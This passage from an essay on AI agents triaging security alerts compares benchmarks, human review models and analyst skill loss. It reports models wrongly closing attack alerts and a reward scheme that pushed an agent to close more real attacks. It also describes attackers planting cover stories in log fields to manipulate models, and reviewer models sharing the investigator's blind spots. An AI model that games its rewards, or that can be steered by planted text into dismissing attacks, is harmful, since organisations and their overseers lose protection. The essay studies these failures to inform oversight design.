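The third test gave much worse results. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large company based on public descriptions of Google's systems. Conventional software combined weak signals into 114 alerts, and two Gemini models judged each one from up to 25 events and some background information. They closed about 90% of the false alarms, but also 21 to 31 of the 59 alerts in which they were shown part of an attack. One attack can set off several alerts, and the models closed every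 alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks.

| | ALERT-BENCH with AIDA | SIR-Bench | Canale's simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases showing an attack | 18% | 60% | 52% |
| Could the model search for evidence? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks missed | 3.1% of alerts | 2.9% of cases | 36–53% of alerts, 31–44% of attacks |
| Harmless cases closed | 98.8% | 73.4% | About 90% |

### Why the results differ so much

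The ability to search explains only part of the gap. When Canale gave Gemini 4 tools for investigating, it missed nine attacks instead of twelve but let through almost three times as many false alarms. The five simpler agents on ALERT-BENCH could also search but missed at least 40% of attack alerts. Model strength doesn't explain the gap, because AIDA ran on GPT-4.1, which is much older than Gemini 4.

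Differences in the evidence probably mattered more. SIR-Bench excluded cases that left too few traces in the logs, and most of the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH came from a scan that produced many similar errors. Canale included faint attacks and harmless activity that resembled them, such as emergency repairs and a product launch. A careful intruder would probably leave evidence more like Canale's. But the three studies differ in so many other ways that the importance of the evidence remains a guess.

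None of the test sets resembles a normal day's alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large SOC, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks. At that rate, 100,000 alerts would include ten attacks, and an agent with the error rates from SIR-Bench would send analysts about 26,600 harmless alerts along with them. The true number would probably be lower, because the benchmark's harmless cases were designed to look suspicious. But an agent with a respectable rejection rate on a benchmark could still send analysts more harmless alerts than they can handle.

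*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026), a study at the Chinese technology company Baidu, used alerts from a working SOC. Software repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions until the agent caught every threat in a sample of 100 past alerts, then picked the version that closed the most false alarms. On later alerts, the agent caught every threat in three of four categories and 80.7% in the other. This is encouraging, but one category had only five later threats, and an agent that caught all five could still miss up to 45% in the long run. The agent was also graded against the analysts' own earlier decisions, so if an analyst had wrongly closed an attack, the agent would be marked correct for closing it too.

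### Can a second model do the checking?

A SOC could have a second model review each investigation much more cheaply than a person could, but the reviewer can make the same mistake as the investigator. The code-auditing models that Liu and Gao tested trusted a tool's false assurances more than its false alarms, and so did six of the seven models from four vendors in their follow-up test. Choosing a reviewer from a different vendor therefore doesn't guarantee an independent check.

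AIDA's one missed attack in the second recording shows how this can happen during an investigation. The strategist searched for a web address that had appeared only once in a long series of requests, so the search returned only the original alert. The adversary and the judge agreed with the strategist because they had the same incomplete evidence. A more independent reviewer would start from the alert, run its own searches and see the first verdict only afterwards.

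Independent searches still don't help if the logs contain a lie, because every model that reads them will see the same lie. In another of Canale's experiments, a simulated attacker wrote cover stories into fields such as a program's command line. One was that a debugging tool had been authorised for an urgent repair. Within eight attempts, the attacker got the weaker Gemini model to close 56% of the attacks it hadn't already closed. The figure for Gemini 4 was 17% within four attempts. Somebody has to check the cover story against a source the attacker can't edit, perhaps by phoning the team that supposedly authorised the repair.

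### The case for autonomy and the case for review

The main argument for autonomy is the number of alerts. Fuchs (2026) says in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that enterprises receive more than 3,000 a day and that two-thirds of SOC teams can't keep up. At ten minutes each, 3,000 alerts would take more than 60 eight-hour shifts. In *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, Kelly (2026) reports a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI, which found that 55% of alerts are never investigated and that only 2% of organisations fully investigate them all. The vendor has an interest in a high number, but Fuchs also says that nearly half of alerts go uninvestigated in many organisations.

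Without an agent, nobody would investigate the alerts in the backlog, so an agent that finds only 60% of the attacks among them still catches attacks the SOC would have missed. This is a strong argument for letting agents work alone on the backlog, but it doesn't justify replacing analysts on the alerts they already investigate.

Agents are also fast. AIDA took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert. In Canale's simulation, an agent that contained attacks automatically stopped them after a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 minutes when a person reviewed every alert. But the agent contained only 17 attacks, compared with 32 under human review, and two of its 16 daily actions affected harmless activity.

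People make mistakes too. The Cloud Security Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), which draws on its study with Dropzone AI, reports that analysts skip more steps as a shift goes on. Even without a misleading verdict, analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial missed about one malicious email in six. A fair comparison has to be between the agent and tired people with too many alerts, rather than an ideal investigator.

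One argument for human review is that agents miss some attacks, which can do serious damage and go unnoticed once the ticket is closed. Another is that analysts have local knowledge that changes constantly. Chen and colleagues give the example of a hostile address that used to require escalation but that analysts can safely ignore once the firewall blocks it. An agent could learn some of this from maintenance calendars and equipment lists, so the second argument will weaken as organisations write more down.

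Accountability is the other argument for review. In the university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied, the analyst closes the ticket even when an agent has done most of the investigation. This makes a person responsible for the decision but doesn't make it more accurate. Someone who approves 500 verdicts in an eight-hour shift has less than a minute for each, and will be blamed for mistakes they didn't have time to find.

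### Five places for a person

A person who approves every verdict has a chance to catch any kind of error if they have enough time. They also need the agent's full record of searches, the evidence against its conclusion and access to the original logs. AIDA keeps a suitable record. Agents can add to it but can't delete from it, and it distinguishes a failed search from one that found nothing. Tsegai and colleagues haven't tested whether analysts use it well, and it would be unwise to assume that they will, given how often analysts accepted false reassurances in the phishing trial.

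Many organisations might prefer to require approval only for consequential actions, such as disconnecting a server. The person approving the action needs to see the evidence for the attack, what will stop working and how to undo the action. They could stop an agent from shutting down the payroll system over a false alarm, but they couldn't catch a missed attack this way, because an agent that detects no attack proposes no action to review.

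One remedy is to treat closing a serious alert as a consequential action. Canale did this with a fixed rule. The model could not close an alert that conventional software had given a risk score of 0.9 or more, and it could close others only if it reported a confidence of at least 0.9. In three simulated runs, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and the model dismissed none of the other 25. In three new runs, it dismissed four of 23. The rule can't help with attacks that never raise an alert, and the whole system detected only 17% of attacks of types its designer hadn't used to tune the detection rules.

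Another person could check a sample of closed cases. They would need the original alert and logs, preferably with the agent's verdict hidden until they have reached their own. A random sample can show how often the agent is wrong, but it is a poor way to catch a particular attack. AIDA closed 1,017 alerts, including seven from the attack, so a random check of 50 would have had about a 30% chance of including any of those seven.

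The sample is more useful if it is weighted towards weak investigations. When the five simpler agents on ALERT-BENCH closed an alert without finding any records, the alert belonged to the attack 18% of the time, about twice the rate for the other alerts they closed. Errors found this way can also improve later decisions. In the Baidu system's design, a single missed threat in the sample triggers a rewrite of the agent's instructions, though by then the attacker may have had days to work.

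Handling exceptions means the person sees only the cases the agent can't settle. The agent should state which question is still open and what it has already tried, so the person doesn't have to start over. This works for mistakes the agent suspects, but confident mistakes never reach the person. In AIDA's main test, the adversary raised only weak objections in all 1,216 cases where the judge kept the original thesis. Those cases included all seven missed attack alerts, so a queue of disputed cases would have contained none of them. Canale's small specially trained models reported a confidence of 0.9 for every answer, so their scores couldn't be used to pick out exceptions at all. It is safer to choose exceptions partly by things the agent doesn't control, such as how sensitive the affected machine is.

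Finally, someone has to maintain the system. This person looks for patterns across many cases, which can reveal faults that are hard to see in a single one. They need the history of the agent's instructions, its results for each type of alert and analysts' corrections. Tsegai and colleagues noticed the problem with empty searches by analysing 6,235 investigations, and an analyst reading one plausible report could easily have missed it.

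Maintenance can also make an agent worse. Canale trained a small model with a system of rewards: one point for closing a false alarm, minus one for closing an attack, half a point for sending an attack to an analyst, and nothing for sending a false alarm. If $p$ is the probability that an alert is an attack, closing it earns more on average when

$$(1-p)-p>0.5p,\quad\text{that is, when }p<0.4$$

The rewards therefore favoured closing an alert with a 39% chance of being a real attack. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts from attack types it hadn't seen. Across six training runs, the figure rose to between 43% and 86%. Canale thinks the rewards may explain the increase but couldn't test this directly. A SOC that rewards an agent for reducing the queue could create the same problem and not notice unless it tests the agent on unfamiliar attacks.

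Many SOCs may not have decided which of these jobs their analysts are doing. In *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a page about a survey of the profession, the software vendor Elastic reports that 79% of SOCs use AI tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow.

### Will reviewers keep the skills they need?

All five positions assume that the person could investigate an alert without the agent. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge questioned the same assumption in industrial automation in 1983. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) quotes her concern that automated systems were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have. In a SOC, junior analysts learn what normal activity looks like by working through routine alerts, the ones agents take over first.

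There is little direct evidence on whether this is happening. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *How AI tools shape expertise in cybersecurity professionals* describes a research project on the question and says very little is known about the long-term effects of relying on such software.

The largest dataset from outside the industry covers learners. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) analysed six years of results from a Carnegie Mellon University hacking competition. Of the people who returned for a second competition before AI tools were widely available, 84% improved their relative ranking, compared with 41% of those whose second competition came after 2023.

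This could mean that people who rely on AI learn less, but a relative ranking can't show that on its own. First-time participants in 2026 solved four times as many hard problems, on average, as those in 2021, so a returning competitor could improve a lot and still fall in the ranking. The earlier group also returned in a single year, 2022, when the organisers had expanded the set of problems. The researchers couldn't see who used AI on which problem, and they don't claim to know the cause.

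The evidence from working staff comes from Swimlane, a security automation vendor that surveyed 500 people at organisations that already use AI. Muncaster (2026) reports in *AI Boosts SOC Analyst Capacity but Limits Skill Development* that 24% said AI had limited their ability to build skills, and 92% were confident they could spot an incorrect or incomplete recommendation. That confidence is hard to reconcile with the phishing trial, where nearly half of the analysts accepted a false reassurance.

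Job satisfaction doesn't reveal the problem either. In the same survey, 91% of those who felt held back were happy with their work, compared with 92% of those who said AI had helped them learn (Zorz, 2026, *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder*). Respondents also reported spending more of their day reviewing AI output, and their greatest worry about expanding AI use was relying on it too much.

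A SOC could measure its analysts' skills by regularly having them and the agent investigate some of the same alerts separately. This would give junior analysts practice and show what the analysts and the agent each miss. For a SOC with 3,000 alerts a day, 1% would be 30 alerts, or about five hours of work at ten minutes each. Because real attacks are rare, some of the 30 would have to be planted test cases.
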